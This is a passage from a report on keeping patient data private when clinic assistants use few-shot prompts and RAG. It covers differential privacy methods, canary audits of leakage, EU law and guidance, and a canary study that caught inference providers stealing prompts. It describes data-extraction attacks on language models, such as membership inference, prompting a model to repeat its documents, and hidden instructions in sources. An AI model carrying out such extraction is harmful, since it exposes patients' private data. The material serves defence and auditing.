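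The legal definition of personal data may still change. In a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, urged lawmakers to reject this. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* gives their reasons, including that the change goes beyond the court's rulings.

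EU governments dropped the new definition. A September draft instead put a similar rule in a separate provision on pseudonymised data (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The position they agreed in October includes an amendment on pseudonymisation, according to White. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October, so none of this was law yet (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

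Even the Commission's version would exempt only organisations that can't identify the person. That might include the company that runs the model, but not the clinic, which holds the restoration table. Deleting the table would not exempt the clinic if it kept the original letters or if the remaining details still pointed to Ms Halvorsen.

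## Can a mathematical guarantee limit what an answer reveals?

Blurring details and averaging the results of several prompts make known attacks less successful, but a better attack might still work. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from an answer, even with an attack nobody has invented yet. It adds randomness so that the system's answers would be about as likely if one record were different.

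### What epsilon limits

Daniel Osei's message is one of the demonstrations in the assistant that sorts messages to the HIV service, and his employer wants to confirm this. Imagine a second assistant that is identical except that another patient's message replaces Osei's. Let D and D′ be the two sets of demonstrations, M the system that answers from them, and S any set of possible answers. The system is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

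Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Osei's message can make an answer at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise be. It can also make an answer less likely by at most the same factor, because D and D′ can swap places. δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

This also limits what the employer can conclude. An answer multiplies the odds that his suspicion is true by the ratio of the answer's probability if the suspicion is true to its probability if the suspicion is false. When δ is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε. The table shows how one answer affects a suspicion that starts at 10%.

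| ε | e^ε | Highest level the suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 4 | 55 | 86% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

The membership inference attack described earlier could raise the same suspicion to about 96% if the prompt is unprotected. An ε of 1 makes that impossible, but an ε of 10 allows near certainty. The limits set by ε are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. Still, the label "differentially private" is not very informative without the value of ε.

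The guarantee doesn't stop the assistant from revealing what it would have revealed without Osei's message. If other patients' messages show that a missed tablet is urgent, the employer can learn this from the assistant, and it will be true of Osei too.

### One record is not one person

In this example, D and D′ differ by one message. If Osei had written two of the demonstrations, replacing one would leave the other in place, so the guarantee for him as a person would be weaker.

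Zhang (2026) reviewed five differentially private RAG systems in *From One Query to Many* and found that all of them protect single documents. If a patient has m documents, the general limit for that patient is m × ε. Suppose Ms Halvorsen has twenty letters in a system with an ε of 10. Her limit is 200, and e^200 has 87 digits, so the formula rules out almost nothing. The allowance for failure, δ, grows even faster. With an ε of 10 and a δ of one in 10,000, two documents raise δ to about 2.2, and the limit is then meaningless because no probability exceeds 1.

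The clinic could merge each patient's letters into one document, but it would need to know who each letter is about. The search would then fetch Ms Halvorsen's whole history even when one letter would be enough. Merging would also leave the cardiologist's remark about Peter Lund's brother in Lund's document, where the brother would not count as a separate person.

Published tests don't show how much this matters. Zhang notes that researchers test private RAG on a collection of patient-doctor conversations and count each conversation as one document, but don't report how many come from the same patient.

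### Voting with noise

Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to give demonstrations this guarantee. Suppose the clinic has twenty labelled messages and wants to know whether a new one is urgent. The system takes these steps:

1. It splits the twenty messages at random into ten groups of two.
2. It asks the model about the new message ten times, each time with a different group as the demonstrations.
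3. It counts the answers for "urgent" and "routine".
4. It adds random noise to each count.
5. It releases only the label with the higher noisy count.

Suppose seven groups vote "urgent" and three vote "routine". Osei's message is in only one group, so replacing it can change at most one vote. The result could stay at 7 to 3 or become 6 to 4 or 8 to 2.

The noise has to be large enough to hide this change. Wu and colleagues draw it from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, but the arithmetic is easier with Laplace noise, which is usually small and occasionally large. Its typical size depends on a number called the scale, b. One changed vote lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, a total change of 2, so noise with a scale of 2/ε on each count gives the guarantee with no δ. The chance that a label wins despite being d votes behind is

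½ × e^(−d/b) × (1 + d/(2b)).

Here "routine" is four votes behind. At an ε of 1, the scale is 2 and the wrong label wins about 14% of the time. At an ε of 0.2, the scale is 10 and the wrong label wins about 40% of the time, so the vote is little better than a coin toss.

If replacing Osei's message changed the vote to 6 to 4, "routine" would win about 28% of the time at an ε of 1. That is about twice as often as before, within the permitted factor of 2.7.

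More groups make the result more reliable, because the noise stays the same size while the lead grows. With 100 groups voting 70 to 30, the wrong label would win less than 3% of the time even at an ε of 0.2. But this takes 100 model calls for each message and at least 100 demonstrations.

### Every answer uses up some of the budget

The employer can't tell from one answer how the vote split, but can estimate it by sending the same message 100 times. If "routine" comes back 14 times, the vote was probably 7 to 3, and if it comes back 28 times, it was probably 6 to 4.

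The ε values of separate answers therefore add up, and people call the total the privacy budget. A hundred answers have a total of 100 if each has an ε of 1, and 1,000 if each has an ε of 10. Zhang reports that the best general calculation lowers the total of 100 to about 83.5 by allowing a δ of one in a million, but barely lowers the total when each answer has an ε of 3 or more.

To keep the total at 1 over a hundred answers, the clinic could allow only 0.01 for each. The wrong label would then win the 7-to-3 vote 49.5% of the time.

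If the clinic stored each answer and repeated it when asked the same question, the repeats would reveal nothing new. But the employer could reword the question, so the clinic would have to set a limit on the total privacy loss in advance and stop using the demonstrations once that limit is reached.

### Why written replies are harder

A vote works when there are only a few possible answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a model can choose among about 50,000 tokens at each position, so there are up to 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token replies. With so many possibilities, ten drafts of a letter to Lund would almost never match.

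The system could hold a noisy vote on each token instead, but every vote would use some of the privacy budget, so longer replies would use more. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies this as a limitation shared by earlier methods. At an ε of 0.1 per token, a 100-token reply would use a total ε of 10.

Wu and colleagues suggested ways to avoid this. In one, the system turns each group's draft into a vector, averages the vectors and adds noise. It then releases whichever of several other drafts is closest to the noisy average. The model writes those other drafts without demonstrations, so they can't contain Osei's words or follow the nurses' style closely. In another, the system privately selects the words that appear in the most drafts, and the model writes a reply from them.

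Tang, Shin and colleagues (2024) instead used the privacy budget once, to write artificial demonstrations. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) describes the method. The model writes an artificial example one token at a time, calculating probabilities for each token from several separate subsets of the real examples. The system considers only the most likely tokens, combines their probabilities with noise and picks one. The clinic might get an invented patient's message asking whether to take a tablet in the morning.

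The clinic could then use the artificial messages to answer any number of questions without further loss of privacy, because later processing of a private result can't weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

The drawback is that this method needs many real examples. In a comparison by Romijnders and colleagues, it used about 100,000. For data in tables, *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) uses private votes to label artificial rows and releases those rows as demonstrations. It can generate useful rows from little more than the range of each column, but this would not work for free text such as a patient's letter.

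### Counting confidence instead of votes

A vote doesn't record how sure the model was, so a group that gives "urgent" a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99. Private PoEtry, proposed by Romijnders and colleagues, keeps this information. It runs the model once with each demonstration and takes the logarithm of the probability of each label. It limits how extreme these values can be, so that no demonstration has too much influence, and adds them up for each label. Instead of adding noise, it then draws a label at random, with higher-scoring labels more likely to be drawn.

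The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on three sorting tasks with eight demonstrations. Where there is a guarantee, ε is 4. The artificial demonstrations came from the much larger dataset just mentioned.

| Method | News topics | Encyclopedia entries | Types of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 65.4% | 71.2% | 68.4% |
| Noisy voting | 65.5% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Artificial demonstrations | 79.8% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
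| Private PoEtry | 86.3% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary prompt, no guarantee | 87.5% | 89.9% | 80.5% |

With only four demonstrations, noisy voting did no better than a prompt with none, and on two tasks it did much worse. Private PoEtry came within three percentage points of an ordinary prompt. Averaged over these tasks and a set of school arithmetic problems, it led voting by 30 points. With 25 demonstrations, voting improved to between 76.7% and 85.7%, about two points below Private PoEtry, whose advantage is therefore largest when demonstrations are scarce.

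These results are for an ε of 4, which is a fairly weak guarantee. One answer can raise a 10% suspicion to as much as 86%, and the limit applies to each answer separately. Romijnders and colleagues used a stricter ε of 1 in a test where a model learned invented names for pictures. With four examples, Private PoEtry was right 35.1% of the time, compared with 89.0% without privacy and 20% for guessing. With twenty examples, it was right 78.7% of the time.

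All the tests required one choice from a short list. Even the arithmetic problems needed only the first digit of the answer. The method can produce longer text by repeating the draw for each token, but these tests don't show how good that text would be. A clinic could consider the method for sorting messages, but not yet for drafting replies.

### Private answers from retrieved documents

Tang, Wang and colleagues use the idea of releasing words in a RAG method called DP-KSA. It fetches 80 documents and has the model answer the question from each one separately. It then ranks words by how many answers contain them and looks for a sharp drop in that count. If the drop is large enough after noise is added, DP-KSA releases the words above it, and the model writes the final answer from the question and those words. Otherwise, the model answers without the documents.

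They tested this on 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge collections and scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with the correct one. On one collection, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.7 without documents, 22.6 with DP-KSA at an ε of 2, and 25.2 at an ε of 8. At an ε of 1, the method generally did no better than using no documents. With only 100 questions, the gain at an ε of 2 could be due to chance.

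The test questions also suited the method. Most correct answers were one to four tokens long, and many documents could supply the same answer. Ms Halvorsen's dose may appear in only two letters, so it would rarely rank high enough for release.

The guarantee again covers one answer, but other designs limit what a whole series of answers can reveal. *Private-RAG* (2025) gives each document its own privacy budget and stops using the document when that budget runs out. DP-SynRAG uses its budget once, to create an artificial collection that replaces the real one. The table compares the totals for a single document, with most figures taken from Zhang's review.

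| System | ε for one answer | Limit after 100 answers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-KSA | 2 | About 192 | The limit weakens with every answer |
| *Private-RAG* | 10 | 10 | Documents drop out after use |
| DP-SynRAG | 10 | 10 | Details missing from the artificial collection are lost |

*ScoreShield* (2026) notes that *Private-RAG* answered 100 questions in tests within a total ε of 10. But in the setting Zhang lists, each document's budget was enough for only one answer. The simpler version of the system also deducts from a document's budget whenever the document seems relevant, even if the search then leaves it out of the prompt. The clinic's most useful letters would therefore be the first to become unavailable.

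Improving these methods would not help with many of the clinic's questions. If a doctor asks what dose the psychiatrist prescribed for Ms Halvorsen, the right answer depends entirely on one or two letters in the collection. Differential privacy requires the answer to be about as likely if one of those letters were missing. Zhang makes the same point about systems that display their sources. A system can't show a letter that isn't in the collection, so if the letter is there, a differentially private system may show it with a probability of at most δ.

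Differential privacy therefore suits lessons drawn from many patients, such as what counts as urgent, but the clinic needs a permission check when someone looks up one patient's record.

### A guarantee for one fact

VAGUE-Gate (Hemmat, Moqadas and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each retrieved passage before the answering model receives it. It offers local differential privacy, in which the holder of the data randomises it before passing it on, so the guarantee should also hold against the company that runs the model.

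The stated guarantee applies to two texts that differ in exactly one "atomic fact", such as a name, a date or an illness. It does not cover a whole letter or person. If a letter contains 24 facts about Ms Halvorsen and ε is 0.3 per fact, the general limit for the letter would be 24 × 0.3 = 7.2.

The proof doesn't establish the limit even for one fact. The method keeps each fact with probability ε. Suppose one letter mentions sertraline and another is identical but leaves it out. At an ε of 0.3, the word has a 30% chance of surviving in the first letter and no chance of appearing in the second. Multiplying that zero probability by any factor still gives zero, so the inequality fails unless δ is at least 0.3, which is a huge allowance for failure. At an ε of 1, the method keeps every fact, so this step gives no protection. Later paraphrasing may hide some facts in practice, but the proof doesn't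 rely on that.

Measurements also suggest that changing ε has little effect on leakage here. With GPT-4o-mini, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduced the rate at which private details survived only from 65.1% to 59.7%, while the relevance of the answers fell from 0.64 to 0.52 on a scale of 0 to 1. Hemmat and colleagues report larger reductions compared with other systems, so the rewriting may still be useful. The clinic should treat the rewriting as redaction and not rely on the mathematical guarantee.

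A valid guarantee may also cover only part of the prompt. In *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) randomise only the labels of the demonstrations. With two labels and an ε of 1, each label stays correct 73% of the time. This would hide whether a nurse had marked Osei's message as urgent, but the message itself would remain in the prompt word for word.

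### Random projection, a defence without a guarantee

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) argue in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* that differential privacy may be more than a system needs to stop today's attacks. They multiply the vectors of all documents and questions by the same secret table of random numbers. The resulting vectors contain fewer numbers but stay roughly the same distance apart, so the search still finds relevant text.

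The researchers' attacks extracted 217 email addresses, web addresses and phone numbers from a standard RAG system with the Enron emails, but only three after random projection. On court documents with Qwen3-4B, leakage fell from 21.3% to 2.1%, while the answer-quality score fell from 97.3 to 95.4. With a smaller Llama model, however, that score fell from 97.2 to 66.7.

An earlier differentially private system did nearly as well on the court documents with Qwen3-4B, with 2.9% leakage and a quality score of 93.5 at an ε of 10. But it was much slower, taking 259 seconds per answer in a timing test on the same kind of documents, compared with about nine for random projection.

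It is not clear why random projection works so well. Yao, Rabbani and Li explain that the search may choose a passage similar to the one it would have chosen without it. But in a standard RAG system, that passage is also a real document, and it enters the prompt unchanged. An attacker who gets the model to repeat its prompt would probably still obtain someone's data.

The researchers assumed in their tests that the system blocks a question after ten repeats and that attackers see only the text of the answers. In one example, the protected system correctly answered which of two film directors was born first, but gave false birth dates for both. The researchers count this as a success because the real dates stayed hidden, but in a clinic, a false date or dose could do more harm than a leak.

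### Testing the limit with planted strings

Both a proof and the software based on it can contain mistakes. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues test systems using a canary, a unique invented string. Before each trial, a random choice with even odds determines whether the canary replaces one of the real demonstrations. The tester then sends a question designed to reveal the canary and uses the result to guess whether the canary was present.

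The canaries were strings of 64 random characters, strings of rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises in the west." In some questions, the model had to label the canary as if it were a new case. In others, it had to give one label if the canary was in its instructions and another if it wasn't. Software then reworded the best questions to make them more effective.

The results give an empirical ε, the smallest ε consistent with the tester's success. If TPR is the share of planted canaries that the tester detects and FPR is the share of trials without a canary that produce a false alarm, it is

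max { ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)) }.

At 90% true positives and 10% false positives, both terms are ln 9, or about 2.2. If the clinic's supplier had promised an ε of 1, this result would show the promise was false, given enough trials to rule out luck. The result would be consistent with a promise of 4 but wouldn't prove it, because a better canary might be easier to detect.

Choi and colleagues tested prompts protected by instructions, then added GPT-5 as a filter to block leaks. The filter stopped an ordinary prompt injection, but the canary test still revealed the planted string every time. The tester needed only a harmless-looking label, so the filter had nothing suspicious to block.

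They then tested noisy voting and the vector-averaging method with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1. Leakage increased with ε for both methods. Voting reached most of its achievable accuracy by an empirical ε of about 0.4, but even without noise it was less accurate than an ordinary prompt. Each model call included only two of the twenty demonstrations. The text produced by vector averaging barely improved as ε rose.

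Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods either leak completely or become much less useful. Their results support this conclusion for instructions and written text, but it is too harsh on voting, which kept much of its accuracy at low measured leakage.

### Do later methods do better?

For sorting tasks, Private PoEtry largely solves the problem of usefulness at an ε of 4. Romijnders and colleagues also tested it with a membership inference attack. On four tasks, the attack's AUC, where 50% is guessing, ranged from 56.9% to 93.9% without protection and from 49.8% to 53.8% at an ε of 1. But they attacked ordinary examples, which are harder to detect than a canary, and the high accuracy in the table was at an ε of 4, a weaker guarantee than an ε of 1.

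In *SnapAudit*, Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025) put Private PoEtry through a harder test, along with noisy voting and two methods for written text. Detecting an ε of 10 requires a false-positive rate below one in 22,000, so a tester needs a very large number of trials. The model gives almost the same answers every time when its own randomness is turned off, so Xia and colleagues saved its answers and simulated the noise hundreds of thousands of times instead of rerunning the model.

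The leakage they measured closely matched the theoretical limits, so the clinic can't count on a wide safety margin. Choi and colleagues had earlier found a large gap between the two at high values of ε, which might have suggested that the formula overstated the possible leakage.

Xia and colleagues also found two errors in earlier designs. A classic formula for Gaussian noise adds too little noise when ε is large, so measured leakage exceeded the promised limit. The method that averages vectors also added too little noise when all the demonstrations were in one group. A clinic buying such a system should therefore ask for canary test results from the actual software, as well as the proof.

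DP-KSA is only a partial solution for written answers. Its answers are slightly better than those produced without documents, but Tang, Wang and colleagues didn't test it with an attack, and its limit on what answers reveal weakens with each one. Artificial demonstrations avoid this weakening, but a clinic with twenty messages has too few to make them this way.

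## Which handling rules should a system's builder follow?

A clinic with twenty old messages can't yet get both useful written replies and a strong mathematical guarantee of privacy, so its builder has to combine several simpler protections. In Europe, the law requires some of these protections, while others are only advice.

### What the law requires and what authorities advise

The GDPR is binding. An organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and must delete the data once that purpose ends. People have rights to see, correct and erase the data an organisation holds about them. The GDPR has no special rules for few-shot prompts or RAG, but the October 2025 guidance from the Datenschutzkonferenz explains how Germany's data protection authorities apply the general duties to RAG. The guidance is not law, but the same authorities enforce the GDPR in Germany, so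 a clinic there would need a good reason to depart from the guidance.

When preparing the documents, the authorities want the builder to remove or anonymise personal data that the answers don't need. For confidentiality, they recommend keeping different groups' data apart and using roles to control who can access which documents and parts of the vector database. Roles also help keep data tied to its purpose. A nurse who both answers patients and handles bills should have a separate role for each job, and switch to the right one before asking a question. The clinic also has to check whether turning a letter into vectors still serves the purpose it received the letter for.

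Normal deletion deadlines can apply to the documents and the vector database. People's rights also cover prompts and answers that contain personal data. If Ms Halvorsen asks what the clinic holds about her, a complete reply includes the demonstration made from her message.

*Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell* is newer advice for public bodies from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD). It treats vectors made from personal data as personal data in most cases, because a similarity search can reveal what the text was about, and it tells them to guard against reconstruction. It also warns that Word and PDF files usually carry their authors' names in metadata, whatever the text contains.

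Advisers disagree about whether RAG is good for privacy. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger's *LLMs with retrieval-augmented generation* cites the discussion of RAG's risks in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a March 2025 paper from the EDPB's pool of experts. It adds that RAG can bring more personal data into a system and send it to outside companies. The German authorities found that RAG can make compliance easier. Whether RAG helps privacy depends on what the builder would do otherwise. A clinic that would have trained a model on its letters is better off with RAG, but one that would have kept its letters away from any model takes on a new risk.

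*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net, 2026) summarises the simpler rules that some governments outside Europe have chosen. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells government staff not to enter personal data into external or public AI platforms. Taiwan's 2023 guidelines bar staff of the cabinet (the Executive Yuan) and its agencies from giving personal information to generative AI, but allow some use of closed models on government premises once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. Both are instructions to officials and don't bind a private clinic. Mainland China has a binding rule, but it applies to companies that offer AI services to the public there. They may not unlawfully keep or pass on inputs that can identify a user.

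The Hong Kong rule is easy to follow and would prevent most leaks in an assistant that uses an outside model, but only by ruling out much of what the clinic wants the assistant to do. The German approach allows the assistant but requires more work from the builder.

### Start with the task

For each task, the builder should ask what the answer would lose without the personal data. An assistant that sorts messages into "urgent" and "routine" probably works just as well without names, as the test by Saha and colleagues suggested. The system doesn't need patients' letters to answer a question about opening hours, so it shouldn't search them. But it needs Peter Lund's drug and dose to reply about his blood pressure tablet.

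Data that never enters the system can't leak from it in any form, including the faint statistical traces that filters miss. But keeping data out requires someone who knows the work to go through the tasks one by one, and the system may answer unexpected questions less well. Patients will also keep putting personal details into their messages, whether the task needs them or not.

The builder should also ask how capable the model needs to be. The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that in a RAG system the facts come from the documents, so a model that has memorised fewer facts may be good enough. A smaller model may be able to run on the clinic's own computers, and then no prompt has to go to an online provider.

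### Write demonstrations about people who don't exist

The builder should remove the three real messages from the prompt. Changing the names isn't enough, because the message would still describe "Clara Nystrom" as a school bus driver in Ostley who takes sertraline. Asking a language model to write new messages based on the real ones is also risky, since Ward and colleagues found that models copied digits from real table rows into artificial ones. It is safer for a nurse to describe a common situation in general terms, such as "a patient asks whether to take a tablet in the morning", and to write an example from that description alone.

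The examples should vary as real messages do, because Sadani and Kumar's tool copied most obviously when every prompt contained the same three examples. The clinic could use a signed message from an elderly man, a message from a mother about her child, and a single line with no name. The reply to the unsigned message would begin "Hello", to show the model what to do when Lund forgets to sign. The other replies would greet "[PERSON_1]". If the model copied that placeholder, the software would replace it with the current patient's name.

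With invented demonstrations, the model can't repeat a real patient's message from the examples, and an attacker can't use membership inference to learn that a real patient was in them. They take a few hours of a nurse's time and may sound less natural than real replies. The model may also still copy from them. Copying an invented dose into the reply to Lund would not breach anyone's privacy, but it could harm him, so the example replies should refer to "your tablet" and leave out drug names and doses.

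This approach suits a clinic with few messages. An organisation with many thousands could consider the differentially private artificial demonstrations described earlier.

### Clean the letters before indexing them

The Datenschutzkonferenz advises builders to remove clutter such as headers, footers and page numbers before dividing a document, and to make each passage a complete unit of meaning. But the header of a hospital letter often contains the patient's name, which shows whose diagnosis follows. Before removing the header, the clinic's software should record the patient's number with each passage and who may read it. It should also divide the hospital's weekly report into one passage per patient.

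Next, the software can remove details that no answer will need, such as insurance numbers, home addresses, relatives' phone numbers and the author names in the file's metadata. Doctors can still open the original letter in the patient's record. The authorities also advise against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources and warn that web searches usually don't meet their requirements for outside data. Leaving such sources out gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions for the model.

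If the clinic removes a personal detail from a letter before indexing it, no question can retrieve that detail and no thief can reconstruct it from the vectors. The clinic also has to clean each letter only once. But the removal affects every later question, so removing too much leaves doctors with incomplete answers. Any detail the detector misses stays in the store until someone cleans the store again. Cleaning also doesn't hide a patient whose illness is rare enough to identify her.

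### Pass on only what the question needs

Much of what the assistant needs is already in separate fields of the patient's record. For a question about a tablet, the software could send the model the drug, the dose, the time since the patient started taking it and any allergies. The software can calculate "started 12 days ago" without sending the model the date. It then replaces the identifiers in the patient's message with labels.

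The table compares what the model receives when Lund asks about his tablet and his sleep.

| Part of the prompt | Old assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Messages from Ms Halvorsen and two other patients | Three invented messages |
| Medical information | Lund's cardiology letter and a psychiatrist's letter about Ms Halvorsen | "Bisoprolol 5 mg, started 12 days ago, no known allergies" |
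| Lund's message | His words, with his name and phone number | His words, with [PERSON_1] and [PHONE_1] |

Sending only selected fields helps prevent the assistant from mentioning a private detail just because it was next to a useful one. This helped in one of the tasks Gupta and colleagues studied, but someone has to choose the fields for each type of question. If Lund asks whether the tablet is safe with his heart condition, the model needs part of the cardiologist's letter. The system can let the model request more data, as long as each request goes through the permission check.

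Labels mainly protect personal data from the company that runs the model and anyone who breaks into it. They tend to make answers somewhat worse, and software can make mistakes when it replaces them with the original details. They also don't protect a name that the detector misses or hide a combination of details that points to one person.

### Compare the draft with the prompt

Before the software replaces the labels in a draft with real identifiers, it can search the draft for real names, numbers and addresses. It can check against its record of the identifiers it removed and the clinic's patient register, and it should find no matches. If "Halvorsen" appears in a draft to Lund, either the detector missed her name or a letter got past the permission check. The clinic needs to know about either fault, even if a nurse corrects the draft in time.

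After restoring the labels, the software should check again that every name and number belongs to the recipient or to someone the recipient mentioned. This would catch a reply to Lund that begins "Dear Ms Halvorsen".

When the software finds a problem, it should hold the draft for a nurse rather than just delete the name, because the rest of the sentence may still describe Ms Halvorsen. The person waiting for the reply should see only an ordinary delay, because a message such as "blocked for privacy reasons" would confirm to her former husband that the assistant had found something about her.

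Nurses will have to deal with false alarms, since names such as May and Rose are also ordinary words. Yao and colleagues found that exact-match searches also miss paraphrases. The check is therefore useful against accidental leaks but weak against a determined attacker.

### Where to redact

The rebuilt assistant removes or checks for identifiers at three points. The table shows how the choice of point affects the result.

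| Where the software redacts | Who doesn't receive the detail | Can the rule depend on the reader? | What happens to a missed identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before indexing | Anyone who steals the search store, the model's provider, the reader | No | It stays in the store until someone cleans the store again |
| After the search, before the model call | The model's provider, the reader | Yes | It reaches the provider with that prompt |
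| In the finished draft | The reader | Yes | The reader may see it |

Redacting before indexing protects against the most people, but it is the least flexible. It suits details that no reader of the assistant's answers should ever need, such as the private phone number of the psychiatrist who wrote the letter. But Ms Halvorsen's doctor will want to find the letter by her name, so the software can keep the name in the store and replace it after the search, depending on who is asking and why.

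Redacting just before the prompt is sent adds a little time to every request, but far less than the model call takes. It is also the last chance to keep the name from an outside provider. Checking the finished draft is too late to prevent that disclosure, but it lets the model work with the full text and catches errors from the earlier stages.

If a clinic can implement only one of the three and sends its prompts to an outside company, it should redact before the model call. If the model runs on the clinic's own computers, the prompts don't go to an outside company, so checking permissions before the search matters more than redacting at any point.

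### Plant canaries and try to get them out

Any of these measures can fail without anyone noticing, so the builder needs to test them with invented data that would harm nobody if it leaked. Suppose the clinic adds a letter about a made-up patient, Odalys Brenchley, who slept badly after starting a blood pressure tablet. Only one test account has permission to see the letter. A tester then logs in under another account and asks questions related to its subject. The tester should word some of them like Lund's and use others to demand that the assistant repeat its documents.

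The tester searches the answers for "Brenchley" and for the details of her case, because a paraphrase would leave out the name. The tester also searches the stored prompts. If the letter entered a prompt, the permission check failed, even if the answer didn't mention the letter.

Each place where data can leak should have its own canary, a made-up string planted there so that its appearance in a reply shows where the leak came from. For example, the invented demonstrations can each mention a pharmacy that doesn't exist. If "Wrenfield Pharmacy" appears in a reply, the model has copied from a demonstration. The name can also go on the list of strings that the software searches for in every draft, so that the check continues after testing.

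A single answer without a leak is weak evidence of safety, because models often leak a fact in some drafts and not in others. If the assistant leaked the canary in 1% of its answers, a tester who asked 300 questions would have about a 5% chance of seeing no leak. A clinic that sends 200 replies a day could have about two leaks a day, if ordinary messages triggered them as often as the test questions did. The clinic should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search settings, since even a more capable model may leak more.

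The tests take staff time, and invented patients can cause trouble if they get into the clinic's real records. For example, a nurse might try to phone Ms Brenchley. The clinic should therefore put canary letters only in the assistant's search store. Even a long series of clean results shows only that the questions tried didn't extract the canary strings.

### Delete every copy together

This system soon holds a letter's contents in many places besides the original file, including passages and their vectors, cached answers, conversation histories, prompt logs, backups, and perhaps a restoration table. If the clinic deletes the file but keeps the vectors, someone may still be able to reconstruct part of the text. If it deletes both but keeps the prompt logs, anyone with access to the logs can read the passages that the assistant used.

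The Datenschutzkonferenz notes that a system can find and delete individual entries in a vector database directly. The builder can give each letter a number when it arrives and attach that number to every passage, vector, cached answer and log entry that comes from it, so that one command can remove them all. The clinic can also use the number to answer a request to see or correct the data. Without it, the clinic would have trouble finding Ms Halvorsen's entries in logs that call her "[PERSON_1]".

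The clinic can test deletion by deleting the canary letter and repeating the questions that used to retrieve it. This is worth doing because deletion did not always work in the commercial assistants that Jarin and colleagues audited.

A system that deletes everything together can still have different retention periods for different records. The clinic may have to keep the original letter for years as part of the medical record, but it rarely needs a full copy of the prompt for more than a few weeks. Keeping logs for less time reduces what a thief can take but makes it harder to investigate a leak discovered months later, so the clinic has to weigh the two. It can usually keep a list of which letters entered which prompt for longer than the prompts.

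### A prompt can leak before any answer exists

The clinic can delete only the copies it controls. When it uses an outside model, every prompt goes to another company, and sometimes to several. Many developers use an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to inference providers, the companies that run the models. According to iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026), encryption protects the prompt only while it travels between these companies. Each company has to decrypt the prompt, so each can read it.

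In November 2026, the security company Dragos published *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), its own account of a canary test of this supply chain. Between July and November, the researchers sent two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services, and the company reports finding three breached providers. The secrets included links to unique web addresses and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the researchers sent each secret to only one place, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt.

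The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about it until Dragos told them. In the largest case, thieves took every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. They tested some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which suggests that the thieves were copying traffic as it arrived. Filtering the model's answers could not have protected those requests, because the model never answered them.

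Dragos has not published the providers' names. The same systems were handling real customers' requests, and the researchers think the thieves almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

Some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called zero data retention, under which a provider should not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. This setting doesn't stop a thief from copying prompts as they arrive. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, said a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

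Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to run models cheaply, some sellers logged their customers' prompts. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took credentials from two prompts and tried them by hand. One of these credentials had arrived through a different service, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers.

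A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. iMagazine reports that OpenRouter later confirmed that the models were MiniMax's, and that the same thing happened when researchers used American companies hosting them. MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted and stored the links and opened some of them. It has since switched this off on the routes it has confirmed. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that, apart from the visits to the links, MiniMax found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than a stolen key that someone tries to use, but it still shows that a company was processing prompts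 in a way its customers had tried to rule out.

Dragos sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but others have confirmed parts of its account. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer particular models), and notified all customers who might be affected. Some of the 125 withdrawals were only precautionary, and OpenRouter said the findings did not show any breach of its own systems. It plans to run similar canary tests continuously.

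The study shows that such thefts happen, but not how common they are. Three is a minimum, since the researchers could detect a thief only by the use of a planted secret. Someone who stole prompts to read patients' letters would have no reason to try a key to a cloud account. An invented patient's name would not reveal a theft at the clinic's provider either, because the thief would have no use for it. The clinic could instead include a unique link or a key to an empty account in some test prompts, as Dragos did.

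Several providers disclosed incidents of their own in the same month:

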